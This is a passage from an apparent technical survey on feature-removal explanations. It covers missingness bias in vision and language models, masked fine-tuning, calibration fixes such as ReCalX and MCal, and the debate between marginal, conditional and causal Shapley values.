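*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* suggested that vision transformers could be a solution, and some later work supports this. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of partly masked images that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly when the masked tokens are discarded. These images were selected, so they illustrate the effect but don't show how common it is.

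Results on medical images are less favourable. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a larger vision transformer, ViT-B16, on brain scans. It detected the tumour in one unmasked scan, but classified the same scan as healthy when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Across the dataset, masking shifted its predictions towards "healthy" even when the masks avoided the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

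They also modified the transformer to ignore the removed patches, following Jain and colleagues. On brain scans, the bias rose to 0.140, from 0.118 for the unmodified network with black patches. It fell only slightly on chest X-rays, from 0.170 to 0.150, and on breast tissue images, from 0.187 to 0.154. An incomplete set of patches is itself an unusual input for a network trained only on complete sets. Medical scans also vary less than ImageNet photographs, which may matter, but Sridhar and colleagues say nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the architecture and the variety of the data.

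### Removing words

Text seems easier, because a word can simply be deleted. But "the film was not good" without "not" is a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and without "film" it is broken English. Researchers remove words in several ways:

- Deletion takes the word out and closes the gap, which shifts the positions of the later words.
- A placeholder, such as a mask token or a made-up "unknown" word, takes the word's place.
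- A zero vector replaces the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network.
- Attention masking keeps the word's position but blocks the other positions from using its content.
- Marginalisation averages the output over substitute words that a language model proposes.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared these methods on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so a larger fall for one method pointed to a problem with how that method represented the missing tokens.

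Attention masking and mask tokens performed best. For BERT on film reviews, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did. For RoBERTa on the same task, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than attention masking did. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising because averaging over the right substitutes should in principle give the best prediction the remaining words allow. The proposed substitutes may have been poor, especially when most of the sentence was missing.

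Even the better methods have a basic problem, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only a mask token. If that token never appeared in the classifier's training data, the classifier's output for it depends on pretraining and the random seed, yet every word's score is measured against that output.

### Evidence from recent language models

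Current language models also drift towards particular answers. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removes nouns from questions about whether one text follows from another. Muse Glimmer 30B then gave the same answer to 96–99% of items on three such tests, and Qwen3.8-27B did so for 90% of items on one of them. With the nouns left in, the most frequent answer accounted for 51–64% of responses.

Removing nouns also destroys information, so lower accuracy was expected. Recentring the answer scores, which corrects a general preference for one answer, separates the two effects. It recovered up to 10 points of accuracy. That part of the loss came from a shifted decision threshold, not missing information. The OLMo 3 models were less affected, so the size of the problem varies between models.

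Removing a single token can also have a large effect. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) deletes one token at a time from questions given to GPT-5.2. Some deletions reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. On a question the model usually got wrong, many deletions raised accuracy to nearly 100%, and some of the influential tokens looked unimportant to a human reader. A removal-based method would give these tokens very large scores, which would correctly describe the model's sensitivity to the deletions. However, a reader might wrongly conclude that the tokens' meaning played a large part in the reasoning.

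Despite such results, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token on the grounds that this introduces no off-distribution artefacts. That can be true only for models that learned the token's meaning during training. Many large language models are trained to predict the next token and never to fill in masks, so the argument about the lone mask token applies fully to them.

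Attention masking removes parts of the input without replacing them with a placeholder. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* to explain models that take both images and text. They block attention to the removed image regions and question words, but always keep the instructions and the markers that structure the conversation. This is sensible, since removing those would probably disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the question.

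The benefit of attention masking varies by dataset, however. Sridhar and colleagues found that it lowered the bias of the language model Llama-3.1-8B from 0.161 to 0.027 on the medical exam questions of MedQA, but only from 0.189 to 0.140 on MedMCQA, a similar set. Deleting the words instead made little difference on MedQA and raised the bias to 0.259 on MedMCQA.

### Training on masked inputs

Another approach is to train the network on masked inputs. Jain and colleagues retrained both image classifiers with half the patches removed. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions much longer as patches disappeared, and the top-k test could distinguish the ResNet's LIME scores from random ones. The transformer with dropped tokens behaved much as it had before retraining.

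For text, Hase and colleagues gave each training batch a masked copy of every example in it, which had the original label and kept between 5% and 50% of the tokens. This improved accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods tested. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to every level of masking. Models such as RoBERTa already fill in masked words during pretraining, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, while attribution may mask nearly all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make the model forget what the mask token means. Their procedure has three steps:

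1. In each training batch, leave half of the examples unmasked.
2. For each of the other examples, draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random.
3. Decide when to stop training by checking performance on both a clean and a masked copy of the validation data.

In tests on 16 classification datasets, masked fine-tuning did not reduce ordinary performance, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable. A simple check shows why it was needed. When every token is masked, a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning fell below this baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning reached it.

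Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test to compare the network's internal activations on masked test inputs with those on masked validation inputs. The test consistently found nothing unusual only when the network had been fine-tuned on masked inputs. This result cannot prove that the inputs are in-distribution, but few studies check for this at all.

Neither kind of training prepares a network for every possible mask. Random masks remove scattered parts of the input, whereas an explanation method may remove one solid region or exactly the most important words. Madsen and colleagues partly address this by testing masks chosen by the explanation methods. They also warn that their method does not transfer directly to models that predict the next token.

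### Filling the gap with realistic content

One can make masked inputs look normal instead of adapting the network to them. In a photo of a goldfish, a generative model can replace the fish with plausible water. For text, *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent words, producing one completed text for each mask. The words to remove are chosen beforehand, so the language model determines only their replacements.

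*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the position of a removed prompt token but lets the token take any value in the vocabulary. The score compares the probability of the response given the actual token with its probability when that token is unknown. The sequence stays the same length and needs no artificial placeholder.

In-filling has its own errors. The generator may add misleading details, in which case the score reflects the generator as well as the network. It may also restore what the method meant to remove. In "she spread butter on her ___", many models would fill the blank with "toast", so removing "toast" would hardly change the output even if the classifier relied on that word. This is more likely with a good generator, because it uses the surroundings to predict the missing feature.

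### Correcting the outputs with temperatures

Some less compute-intensive fixes leave the network unchanged and adjust its outputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) starts from calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated network is right 80% of the time when it reports a probability of 0.8. Networks that are fairly well calibrated on ordinary inputs may be badly calibrated on masked ones.

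Their main theorem shows how this affects scores that measure a feature's importance over a whole dataset. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error, when the network receives the features in $S$ instead of a fully masked input. If $Y$ is the true label, $P_Y$ the distribution of labels and $f_S$ the network's output with only $S$ present, then

$$v(S)=D_{KL}(P_Y\,\|\,f_\varnothing)+I(f_S;Y)-CE(f_S).$$

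The first term measures how far the output for a fully masked input is from the true class frequencies. The second is the information the output carries about the label, and the third is the calibration error. The first term cancels in a marginal contribution $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, leaving the change in information minus the change in calibration error.

A feature can therefore get credit without adding information. Suppose the output contains 0.30 nats of information about the label both with and without feature $i$, but the calibration error is 0.20 without it and 0.05 with it. The marginal contribution is $(0.30-0.05)-(0.30-0.20)=0.15$, entirely because the network is less overconfident or underconfident when the feature is present.

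The remedy, ReCalX, is a version of temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a positive number $T$. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 4, the leading class has a probability of 0.98. Setting $T=2$ halves the difference and lowers the probability to 0.88. ReCalX groups masked inputs by the share of features removed and fits a separate temperature for each group, using the true labels of validation examples. The experiments used 200 validation examples per dataset, each masked ten times per group.

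With zeros in place of removed pixels, the largest calibration error at any masking level fell from 0.418 to 0.013 for ResNet-50 and from 0.262 to 0.008 for a vision transformer. Fitting a single temperature to clean images raised the transformer's error to 0.306, so good calibration on clean images does not ensure good calibration on masked ones. The explanations also became more stable under small changes to the input.

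The evidence for individual explanations is mostly experimental. Decker and colleagues do prove a bound on the average squared error of a single explanation, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\frac1d\|\phi-\phi^*\|_2^2\le2\,CE_{\max}+\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\phi^*$ is the explanation under perfect calibration, and $CE_{\max}$ is the largest calibration error over all coalitions. The second term does not shrink as calibration improves. At 95% confidence it is about 4.9, which is more than the largest possible squared difference of 4 between Shapley values of a probability, since these lie between −1 and 1.

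Temperature scaling also cannot correct missingness bias as Sridhar and colleagues define it. It divides all logits by the same positive number, so the class with the highest logit stays the same, and a masked scan that the network labels "healthy" keeps that label.

### MCal

Sridhar and colleagues designed MCal to correct the predicted classes. The network stays frozen, and a small function transforms its vector of logits $z$:

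$$R(z)=Wz+b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector. With $m$ classes there are $m^2+m$ parameters to fit, or 20 for the four classes of the brain-scan data.

To fit them, one runs the network on clean inputs and on masked copies, then adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for each masked copy matches the class predicted for the clean original. If that class is $c$, the loss for one pair is the cross-entropy

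$$\ell(W,b)=\ln\sum_k e^{(Wz+b)_k}-(Wz+b)_c,$$

where $z$ holds the logits for the masked copy. No true labels are necessary.

The loss is convex, so every local minimum is global. Its first term is a log-sum-exp function, which is convex, and its second is linear. The corrected logits depend linearly on $W$ and $b$, so substituting them preserves convexity, as does averaging over many pairs. Standard optimisation can therefore approach the lowest possible training loss from any starting point. The resulting $W$ need not be unique, since adding the same row vector to every row of $W$ changes no probability. The guarantee applies only to this loss on the training data, not to the quality of the explanations.

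MCal can repair predictions on masked inputs only if the logits still distinguish the classes. Suppose the "tumour" logit minus the "healthy" logit is 3 for clean tumour scans and −3 for clean healthy ones. If masking lowers this difference by 4, the values become −1 and −7, and the network labels every scan "healthy". Adding 4 to the difference restores all the predictions. But if masking makes the difference −5 for every scan, no correction to the logits can separate the two groups.

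Because the bias varies with the amount of masking, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting one calibrator for each masking rate. They tested this on eight medical datasets, using ViT-B16 for images, Llama-3.1-8B for text and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, for tables. They replaced removed parts of images with black patches, removed text with a made-up word and removed table values with column means. Below, "retrained" means fine-tuned or retrained on inputs in which each feature was removed with probability one half.

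| Dataset | Unmodified | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.00067 | 0.00743 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.00882 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.00429 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.00094 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.00901 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.00559 | 0.00501 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.00568 | 0.00002 |
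| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.00661 | 0.00335 |

MCal had the lower bias on seven of the eight datasets, but retraining had about a tenth of MCal's bias on brain scans. The two were nearly equal on PhysioNet.

The comparison favours MCal somewhat, because it uses a separate calibrator for each masking rate but only one retrained network. With a single calibrator for all rates, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Sridhar and colleagues also trained both for longer on the tabular data and found that either could do better. The results are therefore stronger evidence that MCal is a useful alternative that can be fitted in seconds than that retraining is inferior.

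Lower bias should lead to better explanations, and on brain scans LIME and SHAP did score better on sufficiency, which measures how much confidence in the original prediction is lost when only the top-scoring features are kept. But this test also masks the input and applies the same calibrator, so higher confidence on masked scans, rather than a better ranking of features, could explain part of the improvement.

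MCal requires logits, which some commercial models do not provide. It can also overfit when there are many classes, since $W$ and $b$ have about a million parameters for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Using a diagonal $W$ or penalizing large parameters reduces this risk.

### Whose behaviour is explained?

If a fix changes a network or its outputs, the resulting explanations may not apply to the original network. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to training a separate network for every subset. Jain and colleagues raise it about retraining, because two networks can be equally accurate on clean images and still rely on different features.

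Madsen and colleagues reply that people should use the masked fine-tuned model itself. If it performs as well as the ordinary model, there is little reason to deploy the ordinary one, and the model being explained is then the model in use. This answers the objection for a developer who is still building a system, but it does not help someone who wants to know why an existing system refused a loan last year.

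Jain and colleagues drop tokens so that they can use the original weights without retraining. Their experiment supports this choice on ImageNet, where retraining changed the transformer's behaviour very little. On the medical scans, ignoring the removed patches left most of the bias in place, so the original weights are not always enough.

Calibration can be defended on different grounds. Decker and colleagues argue that their temperature adjustments preserve the information in the output, because each one is reversible, and leave the predicted classes unchanged. MCal changes predicted classes on masked inputs, but like their method it keeps the network frozen, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same. A calibrator also arguably changes only the removal convention, which someone had to choose anyway. If it is switched off for complete inputs, the prediction being explained does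 not change.

That defence is fairly strong if the user wants to know how much the visible features support a prediction, but weaker if the question is how the deployed network reacts to real gaps, such as a scan with a missing strip. In that case, the shift towards "healthy" is a genuine fault that calibration would hide. After MCal, LIME assigned less importance to the borders of brain scans, where tumours are rare. This may have removed an artefact, but it could also have hidden a real dependence on the borders.

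Hase and colleagues question whether the original network's scores should have special status. They accept that when replacing features changes a trained network's output, the replacement caused the change. But they argue that people expect a score to reflect what the network learned from data, and its output on unfamiliar masks depends partly on the random seed. The scores therefore describe the function accurately but mislead people about what the network learned. A developer can also shape a network's behaviour on off-distribution inputs so that explanations mislead an auditor.

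Researchers who explain a modified model can at least report how often its predictions match the original's on unmasked inputs. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence that the two models behave alike, because two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs. Frequent disagreement would show that the explanation describes a model that behaves differently from the original, though even complete agreement would not prove that the two use the same features.

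## Dependent features and the independence assumption

Replacing removed features with values from real data can still produce an unrealistic input. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census records. If a coalition keeps the entry "never married" and the relationship column is filled in from a randomly chosen person who is a husband, the resulting record combines two common entries that contradict each other.

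Marginal removal can produce unrealistic combinations of feature values, while conditional removal avoids them. Features in real data are rarely independent, so the two rules usually give different scores, and researchers disagree about which scores are right.

### Where independence enters

The conditional expectation in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values is an average over the removed features:

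$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=\int f(x_S,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

Kernel SHAP replaces $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$ with $p(x_{\bar S})$. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that this is the only step that assumes independence. The regression that converts coalition values into Shapley values works for any value function $v$, so the removal rule can be changed without changing the rest of the algorithm.

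The independence assumption covers only the relation between kept and removed features, as Chen and colleagues note. If the coalition keeps height and removes weight and waist size, both replacement values come from the same person, so they are consistent with each other but may not be consistent with the height.

Marginal and conditional removal agree when the kept and removed features are independent. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) states the condition as zero correlation, which is not enough. Suppose $X_1$ is a standard Gaussian and $X_2=X_1^2-1$. Their correlation is zero, but $X_1$ determines $X_2$. For the model $f(x)=x_2$ and the input $(2,3)$, marginal removal gives scores of $(0,3)$ and conditional removal gives $(1.5,1.5)$.

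### One model, two sets of scores

The difference is easy to calculate for correlated Gaussian features. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so the model ignores its second input. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is $(1,1)$.

Marginal and conditional removal give different values only for the coalition that keeps feature 2 and removes feature 1. Marginal removal draws $X_1$ from its whole distribution, which has mean 0, while conditional removal draws it from its distribution given $X_2=1$, which has mean 0.8.

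| Coalition | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\{1\}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\{2\}$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $\{1,2\}$ | 1 | 1 |

With marginal removal, feature 1 adds 1 in either order and feature 2 adds nothing, so the scores are $(1,0)$. With conditional removal, feature 1 adds 1 if it enters first and 0.2 if it enters second, while feature 2 adds 0.8 or 0:

$$\phi_1=\frac{1+0.2}{2}=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{0.8+0}{2}=0.4.$$

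Rozenfeld gives the general formula for two standardised features with correlation $\rho$ and a linear model with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2),$$

with the indices swapped for $\phi_2$. At the input $(1,-1)$ the model still outputs 1, but the conditional scores become $(1.4,-0.4)$. Someone who knew only that $x_2=-1$ would expect an output of −0.8, so the unused feature counts as evidence against the actual output. The marginal scores are still $(1,0)$.

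### The case for marginal removal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal expectation, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, is itself the correct quantity.

1. The system under study is the trained model. Its inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the outside world.
2. A feature of a real object and the number someone enters into the model are separate quantities. They normally agree, but one can enter a different number.
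3. Keeping a feature in a coalition means setting the corresponding input to a chosen value, which is an intervention.
4. Setting one input leaves the other inputs as they were, so they keep their ordinary joint distribution.

It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],$$

where $do$, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks a variable that someone sets instead of observing. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Setting an input that the model does not use never changes the output, so an unused feature must score zero.

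The health-risk model from earlier illustrates the difference between observing a feature and setting it. Learning that a person is 190 cm tall raises their expected weight, but typing 190 into the height field of a form does not change the weight field.

Janzing and colleagues also consider two binary features that are always equal and a model that outputs the first one. For the input $(1,1)$, conditional removal gives each feature a score of ¼, so the scores don't show which feature the model uses. Marginal removal gives the first feature ½ and the second 0.

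Premises 2 to 4 are hard to dispute for software. Premise 1 is a decision about what to explain, and someone who cares about the outside world can reject it. Even if we accept all four, the argument establishes only what the average output would be after the intervention. It does not show that outputs for impossible inputs tell us how the model behaves on real ones, and the missingness bias of image classifiers is a reason to doubt that they do.

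### A feature computed from two others

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a dataset of two independent standard Gaussian features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and an added third feature, $X_3=X_1X_2$. To evaluate the coalition $\{1,2\}$, marginal removal keeps $x_1$ and $x_2$ but takes $x_3$ from another row. The resulting input almost never satisfies $x_3=x_1x_2$, so the model has to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data.

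The effect on the scores can be arbitrarily large. The three models below give the same output on every row that satisfies the definition of $X_3$. The scores are for the input $(1,2,2)$, where each model outputs 2.

| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | $(0,\,0,\,2)$ | $(\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13,\,\tfrac43)$ |
| $x_1x_2$ | $(1,\,1,\,0)$ | $(\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13,\,\tfrac43)$ |
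| $11x_3-10x_1x_2$ | $(-10,\,-10,\,22)$ | $(\tfrac13,\,\tfrac13,\,\tfrac43)$ |

No test on real data can distinguish these models, and the data do not determine which one a training run will produce. Marginal removal can be defended on the grounds that they are different functions and deserve different explanations. This defence is reasonable for an engineer who worries that the third column might one day contain outdated products. For anyone else, scores of −10 and 22 describe behaviour that no real row will ever trigger.

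Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that the problem can arise whenever the features obey a constraint, because one can add a multiple of that constraint to the model without changing any prediction on the data. This can change marginal scores but not conditional scores, which depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that can occur.

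Marginal removal gives a developer a way to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a small neural network on records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census to predict who earned more than \$50,000. They then fine-tuned it with a penalty on how much its output changed when only the entry for sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate. Under marginal removal, the importance of sex fell to zero, while under conditional removal the two networks had similar explanations.

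The zero attribution is correct in Janzing and colleagues' sense, because flipping the sex entry no longer changes the network's output. But an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the network treats men and women alike, because other entries, such as "husband", still reveal a person's sex.

### The case for conditional removal

Conditional removal instead treats a removed feature as one whose value is unknown. Aas and colleagues want $v(S)$ to resemble the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The conditional expectation is the guess at that prediction with the smallest expected squared error. In the Gaussian example, the best guess for someone who knows only that $x_2=1$ is 0.8, and 0 is a poor guess.

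Aas and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data with three features, for which they could calculate exact conditional Shapley values. With a linear model and Gaussian features, all of their estimators were more accurate than the original Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05, so the independence assumption fails as an approximation even at low correlations. Because they treated any departure from the conditional values as error, the experiment cannot show that those values are the right target.

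Frye and colleagues tested removal methods against a more independent standard of correctness. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, separated the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the five features that break the pattern. Marginal removal failed this test for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional removal failed far less often.

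The histograms of the detector's outputs show that mixing two ordinary points often produces feature values that don't normally occur together, and the detector flags the result as an outlier even though every value came from normal data. An outlier detector is close to the worst case for marginal removal because it is designed to react to unusual combinations. The error rates for an ordinary classifier could be much lower.

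For a network trained on handwritten digits, conditional removal produced maps that clearly showed the pen strokes, while marginal removal produced fainter, more diffuse maps, though a clearer map is not necessarily more accurate. The marginal scores came mostly from coalitions in which nearly all the pixels were present. With more pixels replaced, the network could no longer make sensible predictions.

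### Credit for a feature the model does not use

The main objection to conditional removal is that it can assign importance to a feature the model does not use, as with the score of 0.4 in the Gaussian example. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input. Marginal removal gave it a score of zero, but conditional removal gave it substantial importance because it is correlated with features the model uses.

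Adding body mass index to the explanation also lowered the relative importance of the other features. Conditional scores therefore depend on which columns the analyst includes, even if the model and its predictions stay the same. In the Gaussian example, feature 1 would get the full score of 1 if the analyst had left out feature 2. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact duplicate of a column has a similar effect.

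Giving credit to an unused feature is sometimes useful. If a lender has removed ethnicity from a model that still relies on postcode, a conditional score for ethnicity would reveal the model's indirect dependence on it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues mention this use, but add that simpler tools, such as checking which inputs correlate with the sensitive feature, can also find a proxy.

Rozenfeld makes a stronger objection, that conditional removal treats correlation as causation. In the example, the scores are $(0.2,0.8)$ if feature 2 causes feature 1 and always enters first, and $(1,0)$ if feature 1 causes feature 2 and always enters first. The conditional scores $(0.6,0.4)$ are the average of the two, as though each feature caused the other. His conclusion that the approach is fundamentally flawed seems too strong. The criticism is right if one interprets the 0.4 as an effect of feature 2,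 but the conditional expectation describes what someone could infer from feature 2, and one can infer a cause from its effect as well as an effect from its cause.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on the application. They call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data".

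Their example for the model is a loan decision. They trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict default, and ranked each applicant's features by each type of score. They then replaced up to ten features, one after another, with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

This result is almost guaranteed. In a linear model, the marginal score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean, and replacing the feature with its mean changes the output by exactly that amount. Like marginal removal, the test also changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. But a real applicant who earned more might also have less debt and more savings. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that the preference for explaining the model separates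 the model from the setting where people use it, which makes the effects on real populations harder to assess.

One example where the goal is to explain the data rather than the model comes from cancer research. Researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. A Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero, tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. However, marginal scores did about as well once the researchers switched to Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while computing the conditional scores took six hours.

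There is a more precise sense in which conditional scores describe the data. If a classifier's output equals the true probability $p(y\mid x)$, the conditional value function becomes

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]=p(y\mid x_S),$$

and the model drops out of the formula. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data, using ten yes/no questions about drug use to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of questions and calculated Shapley values from the accuracies of these forests. The results closely matched the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten questions.

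The proposal is useful as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't remove the problem with the engineered feature. A user who wants to explain the model still has to accept scores that depend on impossible inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tries to combine the two approaches by setting the inputs as Janzing and colleagues do, then averaging only over results that lie in a realistic region $Z$:

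$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z].$$

This protects the scores from manipulation outside $Z$, but a feature the model doesn't use can again get credit. In the Gaussian example, suppose $Z$ contains the inputs whose two features differ by at most 1. When $x_2=1$ is kept, $X_1$ must lie between 0 and 2, and its average is about 0.72. The scores are about $(0.64,0.36)$, close to the conditional scores.

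### Adding causal knowledge

Neither the marginal nor the conditional rule accounts for why features are related. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) do so in *Causal Shapley Values*. They use the same $do$ expression as Janzing and colleagues but apply it to the features in the outside world. Setting a feature then also changes the features it causes, but not its own causes.

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, and the temperature is 13 °C on one day in autumn and one in winter. Marginal removal gives both days the same explanation. Causal Shapley values reflect that 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn, and they credit the season with its indirect effect through temperature.

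Frye, Rowat and Feige had earlier proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes enter before their effects. These values therefore do not satisfy the symmetry axiom. The table shows each method's attributions for the Gaussian example, in which the model uses only feature 1.

| Reason for the correlation | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
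|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | $(0.6,\,0.4)$ | $(0.2,\,0.8)$ |
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | $(1,\,0)$ | $(1,\,0)$ |
| A hidden factor causes both | $(1,\,0)$ | $(0.6,\,0.4)$ |
| Each feature affects the other | $(0.6,\,0.4)$ | $(0.6,\,0.4)$ |

The third row illustrates Heskes and colleagues' main objection to the asymmetric version. If a hidden factor causes the correlation, changing feature 2 would not change feature 1, yet feature 2 still receives an attribution of 0.4.

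They also show that asymmetric scores can change when someone adds a causal link of zero strength. For example, a network might output 1 if exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input normally scores ¼. Declaring that the first input precedes the second changes the scores to 0 and ½, although the data and the network are unchanged.

Asymmetric and causal Shapley values both need information that the data alone don't provide. According to the documentation paper for the software package *shapr* (2025), asymmetric values require the user to supply at least a partial causal order, in which features without a known order form a group. For causal values, the user must also state whether a hidden common cause affects each group.

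Even a rough order can change the conclusions. In the census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige specified only that age, sex, race and native country come before features such as education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditional removal but the largest under the asymmetric version, which attributed about 3 percentage points of the network's accuracy to it. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation.

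*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the sensitivity. The method accepts any partial order and gives each feature a weight, and a larger weight makes a feature more likely to enter late. The user can vary one weight and see how the scores change. If no order is known in the Gaussian example, giving feature 2 three times the weight of feature 1 makes it enter last with probability 0.75, and its conditional score falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Varying the weight can move feature 2's score between 0 and 0.8, so the user can at least see that the assumed order matters.

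For images, causal knowledge probably helps less. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other mainly because they show the same object under the same light, and changing one pixel does not change the next. In this situation, shown in the third row of the table, causal removal feeds the network the same unrealistic hybrids as marginal removal and so gives the same scores.

### Estimating the conditional expectation

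Conditional removal requires expectations for up to $2^d$ coalitions, and the data rarely contain enough matching rows to calculate them directly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. If nobody else in the dataset is exactly that height, the average just repeats the original prediction.

According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while shapr estimates conditional ones. For many users, the choice of package has therefore probably determined which kind of value they use.

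**Nearest neighbours.** Aas and colleagues give more weight to training rows that resemble the input on the kept features. If $D_i$ is the distance between the input and row $i$ on those features, the estimate is

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f(x_S,x^{i}_{\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-D_i^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how similar a row must be to get substantial weight. With unlimited data, the estimate for coalition $\{2\}$ in the Gaussian example would be $0.8/(1+\sigma^2)$. This is 0.79 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.4 for $\sigma=1$, and approaches the marginal value of 0 as $\sigma$ grows. A small bandwidth reduces this bias but leaves few rows with substantial weight, so the estimate becomes noisy.

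The method also gets worse as a coalition keeps more features, because close matches become rare. In experiments with ten features, Aas and colleagues tested a combined approach that used neighbours for coalitions of up to three features and assumed a Gaussian or related distribution for larger ones. This assumption gives a formula for the conditional distribution but introduces bias if it is wrong. Neither option is promising for photographs, where a coalition can contain thousands of pixels with a complicated joint distribution.

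**Generative in-filling.** Frye and colleagues filled in the removed features with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. They trained a second encoder to predict the distribution of codes from the kept features alone. They estimated $v(S)$ by sampling several codes from this distribution, decoding each into a completed input, and averaging the network's outputs on these inputs.

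The generator does not depend on the network, so researchers can reuse it for every model trained on the same data. But the generator's errors affect the scores, and checking it on every possible coalition is difficult. Sampling also adds noise and requires many runs of the network.

**A surrogate trained on masked inputs.** Frye and colleagues' other method skips the distribution and learns the expectation directly. It trains a second network $g$, the surrogate, as follows:

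1. Take a training input $x$ and record the original network's output $f(x)$.
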